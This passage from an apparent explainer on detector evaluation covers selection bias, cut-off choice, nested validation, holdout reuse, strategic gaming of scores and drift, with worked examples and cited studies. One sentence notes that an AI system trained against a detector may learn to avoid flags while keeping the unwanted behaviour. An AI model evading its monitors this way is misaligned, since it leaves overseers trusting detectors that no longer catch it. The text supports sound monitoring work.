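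For 20 detectors this gives 87.5%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 87.2%. The chance that at least one of them reaches 85% is 94%. The team would report an accuracy of about 87% and then find that the detector was right 80% of the time.

| Detectors compared, all 80% accurate | Best result on 100 cases | On 1,000 cases | On 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 81.5% | 80.5% |
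| 20 | 87.2% | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 89.4% | 83.1% | 81.0% |

Enlarging the test set reduces the exaggeration much more than testing fewer detectors does. Using ten times as many cases cuts it by about two thirds, while testing 20 detectors instead of 100 cuts it by only about a quarter.

Teams usually test all their detectors on the same cases, which reduces the exaggeration. An easy set of cases raises every detector's result, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors in any two measurements have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 appears about 85% accurate instead of 87%.

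For rare classes, the exaggeration can be much larger than you would expect from the total number of test cases, because recall depends only on the harmful cases, which may be few. If 20 detectors all have a true recall of 70% and each is tested on 20 harmful cases, the best appears to have a recall of about 88%.

Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the best-looking one still helps. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 detectors are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their variance is then 4, and testing on 100 cases adds noise with a variance of 16. On average, only 4/(4 + 16), or a fifth, of a detector's lead over the average is real. The winner scores about 88%, but its true accuracy is just under 82%. With 1,000 cases, the winner scores about 84% and its true accuracy is about 83%, so the larger test gives a better estimate of accuracy and leads to a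 better choice of detector.

### Choosing a cut-off

Someone who tries every possible threshold on one sample is also comparing many detectors, although very similar ones. Researchers routinely do this with the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening test for depression whose standard cut-off is a total score of 10.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by pooling 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treating them as a complete population. The best cut-off for this population, meaning the one with the highest Youden index (recall minus the false-positive rate), was 8. Its recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, was 80.4%, and its false-positive rate was 18.0%. The study then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and found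 the best cut-off for each sample.

| People in the sample | Recall overstated, best cut-off for the sample | Recall overstated, cut-off fixed at 8 | Youden index overstated, best cut-off for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 | 1.2 |

A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, so luck affects recall far more than the false-positive rate.

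A clinic that adopted one of these cut-offs would not lose exactly 6.4 points, because that figure is based on recall at a cut-off of 8. A lower cut-off would really give the clinic higher recall, along with more false positives. The Youden index in the last column accounts for both recall and false positives. No cut-off has an index above 62.4 points in the whole population, so clinics that adopted the cut-offs from samples of 100 would see the index fall by at least 7.0 points on average.

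The cut-offs were also unstable, ranging from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Among the 100 original studies, the best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues got an equally wide range by sampling repeatedly from a single population, although researchers often conclude from such differences that some groups of patients need their own cut-off.

### Choosing features and classifiers

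A builder who also chooses the classifier has more candidates, and so more chances for one to look good by luck. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, took gene-activity data from a colon cancer study and a prostate cancer study and shuffled the labels so that the genes carried no information about the class. They then tried 124 versions of ten standard classification methods. The median of the lowest error rates was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. On shuffled labels, no method can really do better than always guessing the more common class, but a researcher who published only the best result could present either figure as evidence that the genes modestly predict the class.

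A more thorough search can make the bias worse. *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection* compared two ways of choosing genes for a classifier. One ranked genes individually, and the other used a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations and keeps modifying the best ones. Using the same data to choose the genes and to estimate the error made the estimate 3 percentage points too low for the simple ranking and 8 points too low for the genetic algorithm.

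Many researchers rely on cross-validation to prevent this. In K-fold cross-validation, they split the data into K parts, train a classifier on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set. But the performance estimate is still too high if they first chose the features using all the data. They will have chosen features partly because of chance differences between the classes in that data, which includes the cases later used for testing.

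In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) measured the problem on pure noise. Each case had 50 random features unrelated to its class, so the correct accuracy was 50%. When they selected features and tuned the classifier on all the data before cross-validating, the estimates were far too high for small samples and still too high with 1,000 cases. The estimates were close to 50% at every sample size when they held back a test set before making any choices, or when they used nested validation, which repeats every choice inside each round of cross-validation.

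Feature selection caused much more of the bias than tuning did. Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in models that rely less on feature selection.

Another test used data in which ten of the 50 features really differed between the classes. Under nested validation, accuracy rose with the sample size and levelled off at about 77% from around 700 cases. The faulty scheme often gave 100% accuracy with fewer than 60 cases.

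Published research shows the same pattern. In a survey of 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, half had 80 participants or fewer. Reported accuracy tended to fall as sample size grew, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Detectors trained on more people should be more accurate, so the small studies' results must have been inflated, or their problems easier.

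### Why small test sets matter more than small training sets here

A small study has both a small training set and a small test set. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of the two in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. Many small studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more at recognising depression from brain scans. But in a competition using scans from 2,240 participants, 49 teams reached only 60–65% on a large test set.

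Flint and colleagues used scans of 1,868 of these people, half of whom had depression. A standard linear classifier was 61% accurate on the full data. They first varied the training set size from 4 to 150 people and tested every classifier on 300 others. Small training sets sometimes produced very poor classifiers but did not systematically exaggerate results, and accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training cases. Next they kept one trained classifier and varied the test set size. With 20 test cases, its measured accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% and was at least 70% in 30% of the tests. With 100 test cases, it ranged from 51% to 79%.

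A small training set can still lower the true accuracy, as in the nearest-means example, while a small test set can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. Here the classifier approximated a simple rule that it could learn from a few dozen scans, so the size of the training set mattered little. A detector that must learn many kinds of harmful case could behave quite differently.

Small test sets gave results that were too low as often as too high, so they can't by themselves bias a whole literature upward unless someone also leaves out the low results. Flint and colleagues point to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies. A journal that does this picks the best of many noisy measurements, as the team with 20 detectors did, even if every researcher tested only one detector and reported the result honestly.

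### Is this really Goodhart's law?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats overfitting as an instance of the law. The goal is accuracy on new cases, but training or selection maximizes the measure, which is accuracy on a sample. This fits the regressional mechanism exactly.

But statisticians can explain the disappointment without Goodhart's law. *Using ordinal outcomes to construct and select biomarker combinations for single-level prediction* distinguishes two biases. Resubstitution bias comes from fitting a model and measuring its performance on the same data. Model selection bias comes from choosing among models by their measured performance, and correcting each model's estimate for resubstitution bias does not remove it. The 20 detectors have only model selection bias, and the formula for the highest of 20 draws accounts for all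 seven points. Goodhart's law on its own does not predict the size of the exaggeration or how fast it shrinks with more test cases.

Goodhart was also concerned that when a government tries to control an economic quantity, people and banks respond, and the old statistical pattern can disappear. There is no such response in the example with 20 detectors. The test still measures each detector as well as it did before the team chose one, and only the highest result is misleading.

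"Selection bias" is therefore the more precise name for this part of the problem. It also suggests the right remedy, which is to test the detector again on new cases from the same population. That removes the exaggeration. Goodhart's law is more useful as a reminder of what such a test would miss. If spammers later reword their messages, a detector can pass every new test on last month's email and still fail next month.

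### When selection does harm

The team with 20 detectors lost nothing by picking the winner, because all 20 were equally good. In other situations, choosing the highest measured value gives a worse result than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out when this happens, using the model

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ is the error in the measure. They let selection become stricter, keeping only the top 10% of M, then the top 1% and so on, and studied what happens to G. When ξ is independent of G, the answer depends on the tails of the two distributions.

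| Goal | Error in the measure | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

If errors follow a power law, extreme errors are far more common than under a normal curve. Almost all of the very highest values of M then come from enormous errors, so ranking at the top gives almost no information about G. Even a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal can be unsafe for choosing fewer than the top 14%.

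El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses stricter definitions. In the benign form, M and G become uncorrelated among the top values but G still rises to its maximum, as in the first row of the table. In the weak form G stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. On these definitions the third row is only weak, because G falls back to its average and no further.

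Sampling noise in a test is much closer to the first row, because a measured accuracy cannot exceed 100% and so has no heavy tail. If detectors are tested on equal numbers of independent cases, Bayes' rule implies that a detector that gets more cases right has an expected true accuracy at least as high as one that gets fewer right, whatever the spread of true accuracies. The winner's true accuracy tends to be lower than its measured accuracy, but choosing it is still no worse on average than choosing a lower scorer.

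That result can fail when the tests differ in size. Suppose ten detectors are 80% accurate and are each tested on 1,000 cases, while ten others are 75% accurate and are each tested on 50. On average, the highest test score will be about 82% in the first group and about 84% in the second. A team that picks the detector with the highest score will choose one of the worse detectors about 73% of the time. The detector it picks will have a true accuracy of about 76% on average, compared with 77.5% if it picked at random.

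Selection can also do harm when the detectors that look best do so because of a flaw. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to depend on the goal. If both are normally distributed, with variance a for the goal, variance b for the error and covariance c between them, then each extra point of M changes the expected value of G by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of G with M, and the denominator is the variance of M. If c is below −a, the result is negative, and selecting for a higher measure lowers the goal. This cannot happen if the goal varies more than the error, because the size of c is at most √(ab), which is then less than a.

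Shortcuts that also work on the test data can produce such a negative covariance, because the detectors that rely on them most may do best in the test and worst in use. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the errors have one of 5 points, and the correlation between them is −0.6, then a = 4, b = 25 and c = −6. Each extra point of measured accuracy then predicts about 0.12 points less true accuracy.

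El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more dramatic example from a simulated recommendation system. Their measure of satisfaction correctly represented what users liked but underestimated how much past recommendations would change their tastes. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting reached 56,539. They present this as suggestive, not as evidence that real systems behave this way. They also say it isn't yet clear how to use their theory to predict overfitting, because nobody knows the probability distribution of the models that training produces.

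### Fixing the choice in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold before looking at the test cases. In the PHQ-9 study, fixing the cut-off at 8 removed nearly all the bias at every sample size. But Levis and colleagues knew 8 was the best cut-off because they had data on the whole population. A builder who fixes a poor threshold in advance gets an unbiased estimate of the detector's performance, but the detector is still poor. Levis and colleagues recommend taking cut-offs from large studies or from meta-analyses, which combine many studies, and reporting results for every cut-off so that others can combine them without bias.

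*The CloudUPDRS smartphone software in Parkinson's study* deals with this trade-off by reporting several results. The most conservative result uses a single feature and a standard classifier fixed in advance, and probably understates the achievable accuracy. The most optimistic uses the feature and classifier that scored highest, and probably overstates it. Readers can compare the results to see how much of the reported accuracy depends on choosing the feature and classifier after seeing the scores.

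### Nested validation

Nested validation allows a builder to make choices from the data and still get a fair estimate:

1. Set aside one part of the data.
2. Use only the rest to choose the features, settings and threshold, with a second round of cross-validation if necessary.
3. Test the resulting detector on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for every part and average the results.

The average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including its selection steps. The final detector, trained on all the data, may perform better or worse than this average. Nesting also doesn't protect a team that runs 20 procedures and reports the one with the highest nested estimate, because that choice happens outside the loop.

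Another option is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original data with replacement and repeats the procedure on each. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* used it to check a model that predicts how patients with a hormonal disorder will respond to a drug. The study had only 49 patients and compared 11 classifiers. On average, 26% of the 1,000 refitted models classified a patient differently from the original model. For six patients, most of the refitted models disagreed with the original. Even a fair accuracy figure would not have shown how much each patient's classification depended on the sample.

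These corrections have existed for decades, but researchers have often ignored them. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* cites a review of 129 articles on models that predict the course of cancer. Only three of those articles had corrected for optimism.

### A fresh test set

A team can also choose the winner on one test set and measure it on another. If the team tests the winner of the 20 detectors on 100 new cases, its result averages 80% again. That result is unbiased but can still be imprecise, because it will fall between about 72% and 88% in 95% of such tests. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to between 77.5% and 82.5%. Flint and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their trained models so that other groups can test them on their own patients, which would provide large test sets without anyone sharing medical data.

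A team without fresh cases can instead allow for the number of detectors it compared. To be 95% confident of a lower limit on one detector's accuracy, it subtracts about 1.6 standard deviations from the measured value. To be 95% confident that the limits hold for all 20 at once, it subtracts about 2.8. With 100 cases, this increases the margin from 7 points to 11. The correction works only if the team listed the detectors before seeing any test results.

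### Reusing a test set safely

In practice, builders look at a test result, change the detector and test again on the same cases. Each new candidate depends on earlier results, which can inflate measured accuracy far more than choosing the best from a fixed list. Suppose a team tests 1,000 useless detectors, which guess by coin flip, on the same 100 cases. The best appears about 66% accurate. If the team instead takes a majority vote of the detectors that scored above 50%, the combination appears about 97% accurate on those cases but is right only half the time on new ones.

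Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to reuse a test set, which they call a holdout set, without this happening. The analyst can see the training set but can reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a detector.
2. The program compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set.
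3. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, it reports the holdout accuracy with some random noise added.

An analyst whose detector has not overfitted learns only one yes-or-no fact about the holdout set. The noise limits how much any answer can depend on one case. This idea comes from differential privacy, a theory for publishing statistics about people without revealing facts about any individual. As a result, the number of questions the analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The number of times the analyst may submit an overfitted detector grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) highlights this limit and proposes an alternative.

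SparseValidate, a second method by Dwork and colleagues, shows why short answers are safer. If an analyst chooses a detector without any help from a holdout set of 1,000 cases, the chance that its accuracy measured on that set is wrong by ten points or more is at most about 4 in a billion, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the analyst first gets 20 yes-or-no answers from the holdout set, there are 2²⁰ possible series of answers, or about a million, and each leads to one final detector. The upper limit on the chance of such an error is therefore about a million times larger, or about 0.4%.

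With a holdout set of 100 cases, the same inequality limits the chance of such an error to 27% for one detector, and a single yes-or-no answer doubles that limit to 54%. The guarantee is then almost useless, so a team with only 100 test cases should use them once, after it has made every choice.

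## When people change their behaviour in response to a threshold

Testing a detector on fresh cases corrects for lucky selection only if later cases come from the same population. The threshold can alter that population, because some people change their behaviour once they know which scores will get them a loan or a benefit, or get a message past a spam filter. This is how the causal and adversarial mechanisms of Goodhart's law arise.

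### Changing the score without changing the quality

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a classifier could use the number of books to predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and can change his features at a cost. Jury wants each decision to match Contestant's true class before the change. Contestant receives 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if not, so he changes his features to be accepted only if that costs less than 2. For people far below the threshold the cost is too high, so only those close to it respond.

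Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, with applicants spread evenly over the scale. Each applicant's score initially equals his true quality, and the bank wants to lend to everyone whose quality is at least 50. Raising a score by one point costs one unit and a loan is worth ten, so anyone less than ten points short of the cut-off will raise his score to reach it. He might do this by hiding a debt, which changes only the score, or by repaying it, which also changes his quality. The table shows the results for every 100 applicants.

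| Cut-off | What applicants change | Accepted | Accepted but unqualified | Qualified after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | score only | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 60 | score only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | score and quality | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 | score and quality | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If applicants change only their scores, the bank can restore perfect accuracy by raising the cut-off to 60, because only people with a true quality above 50 will find it worthwhile to reach 60. Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted cut-off is best whenever the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, as it is when buying books. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable in general.

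The higher cut-off burdens qualified people, because those just above the true cut-off now have to raise their scores to be accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes this point with a similar example. If applicants can really improve, the higher cut-off also discourages the ten people between 40 and 50 who would have become good borrowers. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) makes the same objection, that shifting the cut-off can classify everyone correctly and still miss the chance to encourage improvement. Whether people improve or manipulate the score depends on how difficult each is. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), everyone who responds at all manipulates the score if real improvement is difficult enough.

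Raising the cut-off also works less well when only some people manipulate their scores. If half of the applicants do so, a cut-off of 50 accepts five unqualified applicants in every 100, and a cut-off of 60 rejects five qualified ones. Any cut-off in between produces some of both mistakes, and the total is still five.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features. For example, removing a link loses a spammer revenue, while adding words is easy. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard linear one even when there was only a little manipulation, and even when the assumed costs were partly wrong. But they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real ones, and they describe their cost figures as "rather arbitrary".

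An AI system's score can also improve without its quality improving. A system that developers train or select against a detector may learn to avoid flags while keeping the behaviour they wanted to remove.

### What happened at two known cut-offs

In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A computer rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected any rated worse than the cut-off. Loan officers could not override the computer, but they could change the information they had entered and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

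The bank's official records kept only the last rating for each application. A separate risk-management system, which most officers didn't know about, had stored all 442,255 attempts. Officers made more attempts when the first rating was close to the cut-off, and the number jumped for applications that had just failed. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, and the jump moved to 11.

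In one case, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step short of approval. The officer changed the income entered to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, which gave a rating of 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, so he or she went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Some repeated attempts could have been honest corrections. To check, Berg and colleagues looked at later defaults. After they adjusted for differences between loans, customers and officers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts predicted a 10–15% higher default rate. Defaults were also more common when officers had made the attempts quickly. Honest corrections should have made the ratings more accurate, so this pattern suggests manipulation.

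In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) found similar behaviour in Colombia. The government gave families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with a score of 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials organised the interviews that determined the scores. Camacho and Conover analysed records of about 18 million people, collected between 1994 and 2003. Officials learned the scoring formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at 47.

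A change in the economy would not have produced a break at that exact score, though it could have made more families poor. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which gave nobody a reason to cheat, showed a smooth distribution. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, as one would expect if politicians were using eligibility to win votes.

Camacho and Conover also looked for places where an unusually large share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47. That figure is weaker evidence than the break, because the interviews concentrated on poorer neighbourhoods, where many honest scores would also be below 47. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the score itself.

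In the bank, and apparently in many of the Colombian cases, someone other than the person being scored changed the data. A designer who considers only how hard it would be for an applicant to cheat can therefore badly underestimate the problem. Keeping the formula secret may not help much. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, and the loan officers could do this by changing a number and trying again.

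### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

People often respond to changing data by retraining the classifier. Suppose everyone in the loan example manipulates only the score, and the bank starts with a cut-off of 50. After each round, the bank learns every applicant's true quality. It then chooses the whole-number cut-off that would have made the fewest mistakes on that round's scores, keeping the old one if there is a tie.

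In the first round, ten unqualified applicants in every 100 raise their scores to exactly 50. A cut-off of 51 would have excluded them and only one qualified applicant, so the bank adopts it. The next applicants aim for 51, and the bank moves to 52. This continues until the cut-off is 55. Of the ten applicants who have raised their scores to 55, five are qualified and five are not, so the bank stops there because a higher cut-off would exclude more qualified applicants than unqualified ones. At 55, the bank makes five mistakes per 100 applicants.

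A cut-off of 60 would produce no mistakes, but the bank cannot tell this from its data. Among applicants who aimed for 55, a cut-off of 60 would wrongly reject ten, but these applicants would have aimed for 60 if the bank had announced that cut-off.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such feedback. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or features it concerns. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears when someone uses rule θ. There are then two different goals:

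- A rule is **performatively stable** if no other rule has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that the rule itself produces. Retraining would leave it unchanged.
- A rule is **performatively optimal** if its average loss on its own data is at least as low as every other rule's average loss on the data that the other rule would produce.

In the loan example, 55 is stable but not optimal, while 60 is both.

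Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule under three conditions. The first limits how strongly the data respond. If the rule's parameters change by some distance, the data may move by at most ε times that distance, where the movement of the data is the average distance that cases must travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. The second is that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. The third is that the slope of the loss changes smoothly, by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. Retraining then converges if

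ε < γ/β

A change in the rule moves the data by at most ε times as much, which moves the best new rule by at most β/γ times as much again. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The stable rule is also close to the optimal one if the data respond only weakly and the loss does not change too steeply with the data.

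*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the theorem guarantees nothing if any of its conditions fails. The bank was minimising the number of wrong decisions, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the loan example, which has several stable cut-offs.

Retraining can also go on for ever without the predictions settling. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Something similar could happen if police sent patrols wherever a model predicted crime, the patrols prevented the crime, and the retrained model then predicted crime elsewhere.

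The researchers also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a classifier on 18,357 real credit records. Borrowers could adjust three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The classifier settled within a few rounds of retraining when these features were hard to change, but not when they were very easy to change.

### The most accurate rule can reward the wrong people

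An optimal rule can gain accuracy by making people more predictable. A simplified version of a coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows how. Suppose a forecast of ½ + θ for heads makes the true chance of heads 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the true chance. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin less random, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

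Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, found a more troubling version of this effect. In her model, each person knows the classifier's rule and then decides whether to comply with a standard, such as paying taxes honestly. Complying makes a person worse off by an amount that varies from person to person, following a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 1. The classifier then receives a noisy signal of what the person did. The signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 if the person complied and 0 if they did not. Being judged compliant leaves a person five units better off than being judged non-compliant.

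Penn proves that the most accurate rule always sets a threshold and rewards either everyone whose signal is above it or everyone whose signal is below it. Penn starts from any other rule and finds a threshold rule that gives people the same incentive to comply. The two rules therefore produce the same level of compliance, and the threshold rule classifies at least as accurately.

In her example, the most accurate rule rewards people with low signals, although low signals are evidence of non-compliance. For comparison, the table includes two other rules calculated from the same model.

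| Who receives the reward | Share who comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23% | 77.3% |
| Signals above 0.5 | 88% | 69.1% |
| Signals above −0.1 | 81% | 78.7% |
| Signals below −1.4 | 13% | 79.8% |

Penn gives 80.1% for the last rule because she rounds the intermediate figures, but the order is the same. The rule rewards about 8% of those who do not comply and under 1% of those who do. Complying reduces a person's chance of a reward, so most people stop complying. The classifier then labels most people correctly simply because it labels nearly everyone non-compliant.

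The perverse rule is about one percentage point more accurate than the best rule that rewards high signals, but its compliance rate is 68 points lower. A designer who wanted compliance would choose the second row, which has the lowest accuracy in the table. Accuracy measures how well decisions match behaviour, so it can rise when behaviour becomes worse but easier to predict.

This is a mathematical possibility, but Penn doesn't claim that any real system works this way. The designer in her model knows how burdensome compliance is across the population and can predict exactly how people will respond. A builder who trains on past data doesn't know this, but could still move towards a perverse rule by deploying several rules and keeping the most accurate.

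### When deterrence makes a detector look worse

Conversely, a detector can improve behaviour but appear to fail. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, and receives 1,000,000 benign cases and 10,000 attacks a month. After attackers learn that most attempts fail, attacks fall to 500 a month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 500 |
| Attacks flagged | 9,000 | 450 |
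| Attacks missed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Benign cases flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 31% |

Neither error rate has changed, and the number of successful attacks has fallen by 95%. Precision has dropped only because attacks have become rarer. But the staff who check flags now find that more than two in three are false, so they may want to raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

A higher threshold could undo the deterrence. If the scores of benign cases and attacks are normally distributed with the same spread, restoring precision to 90% would reduce recall to about 66%. An attacker's chance of getting through would rise from 10% to 34%, and more attackers might try again.

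A real fault could cause the same fall in precision. With 10,000 attacks and 90% recall, precision would be 31% if the false-positive rate rose to 2%. The number of flags would distinguish the two causes, rising from 10,000 to 29,000 with the fault but falling to 1,450 with deterrence.

Evasion is harder to rule out. Perdomo and colleagues note that people who commit fraud adapt to the systems meant to catch them. Suppose there are still 10,000 attacks, but attackers have changed their methods and recall has fallen to 4.5%. The detector again flags 450 attacks and 1,000 benign cases, so precision is again 31%. The flags look the same as they would after successful deterrence, but the detector is missing 9,550 attacks instead of 50. To tell evasion from deterrence, the operator needs evidence about the cases the detector did not flag.

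## What drift is and which kinds change the error rate

**Drift** is any change after deployment in the cases, their labels or their scores. Attackers may change their methods, a hospital may admit different patients, a university may change its rules on AI editing, or a developer may replace the language model whose activations a probe reads. Some of these changes raise the error rates and others leave them unchanged.

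### Four kinds of drift

Write x for the features of a case, y for its class and s for its score. There are two ways to split the probability of meeting a case with features x and class y:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p denotes the probabilities when the builder set the threshold, and q denotes those that have changed since then. The notation for the first three kinds of drift comes from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

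- **Covariate shift:** the mix of cases changes, but a case with given features is as likely to be harmful as before. p(x) × p(y | x) becomes q(x) × p(y | x).
- **Label shift:** prevalence changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. p(y) × p(x | y) becomes q(y) × p(x | y).
- **Concept drift:** the cases look the same, but which of them count as harmful changes. p(x) × p(y | x) becomes p(x) × q(y | x).
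- **Score drift:** the cases and their classes stay the same, but a changed system produces the detector's inputs, so the same case gets a different score. p(s | x) becomes q(s | x).

A laboratory that replaces its blood analyser can cause score drift, as can a developer who updates a monitored language model.

Papers use these names differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that data-stream researchers often use "concept drift" for every kind of change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in p(x), and calls it "pure" when p(y | x) stays fixed.

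### What each kind does to the error rates

At a fixed threshold, the two error rates and AUROC depend only on the distribution of scores within each class, while precision also depends on prevalence. The table shows how one or two cases of each kind of drift affect the running example, which has a threshold of 2.326 and a starting prevalence of 1%.

| Change | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
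|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 27% | 92% |
| Covariate shift: cases that score 1 or more become twice as common | 1.7% | 40% | 27% | 91% |
| Label shift: prevalence falls to 0.1% | 1.0% | 37% | 4% | 92% |
| Concept drift: 1,000 benign cases in 100,000 now count as harmful | 1.0% | 19% | 28% | 71% |
| Score drift: all scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 14% | 92% |
| Score drift: all scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 47% | 92% |
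| Benign scores spread out by 20% | 2.6% | 37% | 13% | 90% |

Covariate shift can change the false-positive rate even though the right answer for each case and the detector's answer both stay the same. The false-positive rate is an average over benign cases, so it rises if more of them are of a kind that the detector often flags. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists covariate shift among the changes that alter p(x | y), which determines both error rates. In the table, the extra cases all score 1 or more, so a larger share of each class now reaches the threshold. Precision stays the same only because the numbers of benign and harmful cases above the threshold have both doubled. A different change in the mix could change precision too.

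Label shift leaves both error rates and AUROC unchanged. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) notes that it is most plausible when the class causes the features. A flu epidemic, for example, gives more people a fever without changing how often flu causes one. The threshold may still need to change. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the cost rule gives a best threshold of 1.80 at 1% prevalence and 2.96 at 0.1%.

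The concept drift in the table could come from a new policy. Suppose a company starts to forbid a kind of request it used to allow, and the 1,000 affected requests still score like benign ones. The detector flags only ten of them, so recall falls by almost half. It still flags the same 1,362 cases with the same scores, so nobody could notice the change from the scores alone.

Score drift can resemble concept drift to someone who sees only the scores. In the running example, a case that scores exactly 2.326 has a 12.5% chance of being harmful. After all scores rise by 0.5, a case with that score has only a 5% chance, even though no case has changed class.

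### Why AUROC cannot certify a threshold

When all scores rise by 0.5, the false-positive rate more than triples, but AUROC does not change. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score preserves that order. If every score rose by 5, the detector would flag 99.6% of benign cases and still have an AUROC of 92%.

A wider spread of benign scores lowers AUROC only from 92% to 90%, but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6%. The drop in AUROC would be easy to overlook because it is about as large as the standard error of an AUROC measured on 100 cases of each class.

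AUROC can also fall sharply while the false-positive rate stays the same, as in the concept drift example. Only the error rates at a threshold can therefore show whether it still works, not a ranking measure such as AUROC.

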